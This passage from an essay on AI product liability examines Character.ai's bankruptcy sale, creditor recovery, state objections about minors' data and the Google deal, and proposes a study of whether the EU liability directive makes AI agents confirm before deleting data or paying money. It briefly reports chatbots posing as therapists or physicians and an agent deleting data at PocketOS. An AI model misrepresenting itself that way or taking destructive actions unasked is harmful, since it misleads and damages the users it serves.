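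Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims usually wait behind lenders with collateral and the professionals handling the case, then share what is left with other creditors. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the winning bidder for the Character.ai platform, offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The two cash payments total $44.7 million, about what the company had been losing every five months.

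Suppose creditors like these recover ten cents of each dollar they are owed. If the household agent's vendor expected to pay its own creditors at the same rate, the $4 of harm that a confirmation step prevents would cost it only 40 cents, so it would not spend $1 on the step.

The buyer is meant to take over without the company's past liabilities. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its offer was only $10 million, also required a court order that it would not be liable for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale. Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the seller's assurances about age checks would lapse at closing, and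 that the buyer did not commit in the contract to any safety rules afterward.

A reasonable argument for protecting the buyer is that if it inherited every past claim, it would pay less or walk away, leaving the injured families even less to share. The protection also doesn't cover what the chatbots do after the sale. But a new company that owns little except the platform could run out of money after one large judgment. Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character Technologies chose it as an opening bidder. A judge then made Character Technologies reveal who was behind the bidder. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. An investor generally isn't liable for the debts of a company it funds.

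Regulators may have more influence over the platform's design at this stage than injured people do. Forty-one states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale in November, arguing that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that state consumer and chatbot laws require (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Eight days after California announced the objection, the company said that no accounts of users under 18 would go to the buyer. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

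In an October filing described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states also say the company marketed its platform as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks. Their later objection mentions users who confided in characters posing as a "therapist" or a "physician" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) quotes the announcement). This is the most serious form of the mismatch between a modest label and a broad ability, and the company may soon have almost nothing left to pay with.

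In August 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character's technology, six months after Sewell Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued. Much of the money went to Character's shareholders, and its founders returned to Google. Shareholders generally keep such payments even if the company later fails. A claim against Google as a component maker was therefore valuable because Google can pay. The easier it is to hold a solvent model developer liable, the less a vendor's bankruptcy weakens the pressure for safer design.

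### A study that could settle the question

A good study of AI agents would have to separate the effect of liability from the effects of press coverage and regulation, which usually come at the same time. Comparing American states would be difficult because a vendor normally ships the same software to all of them. The new European directive allows a better comparison, because from December 9 it covers destroyed private data but not money that an agent sends to a thief.

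Researchers could subscribe to, say, 60 agents in Europe and the United States and give each the same tasks every month. They would ask each agent to tidy a folder that contains the only copy of a record, put a forged bill in its inbox, and ask it about a child's fever. For each task, they would record whether the agent stopped to ask, whether it did harm, and whether it completed the legitimate part of the work. They would also save the advertisements and terms of use, so that they could distinguish changes in an agent's default behavior from changes in its disclaimers.

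Suppose that over two years the share of European agents that ask before deleting files rose from 40 to 70 percent, while the share that ask before paying a new account rose from 40 to 55 percent. Press coverage and general caution would probably affect both, so the extra 15 percentage points for deletions would be a first estimate of the effect of liability. The estimate would be more convincing if the gap did not appear among the same vendors' American agents. Agents sold only for office work would be another check, because the directive does not cover data used for work.

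The estimate could still be too low, because vendors have known about the directive since 2024 and may have changed their agents early, and because a vendor that improves its European version may give Americans the same update. It could be too high if a famous deletion, like the one at PocketOS, frightened European vendors more than American ones. Some countries are also adopting the rules late, which complicates the dates but gives researchers another comparison.

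An insurer could run a cleaner experiment by offering a randomly chosen half of its AI vendors a lower premium for turning on confirmation by default. It could then measure how many accepted and compare the two groups' claims. This would test whether pricing risk changes design, but not whether lawsuits lead insurers to set such prices. The European study should begin quickly because the best baseline is how agents behave before the new rules apply, and as of December 5 only four days remained.
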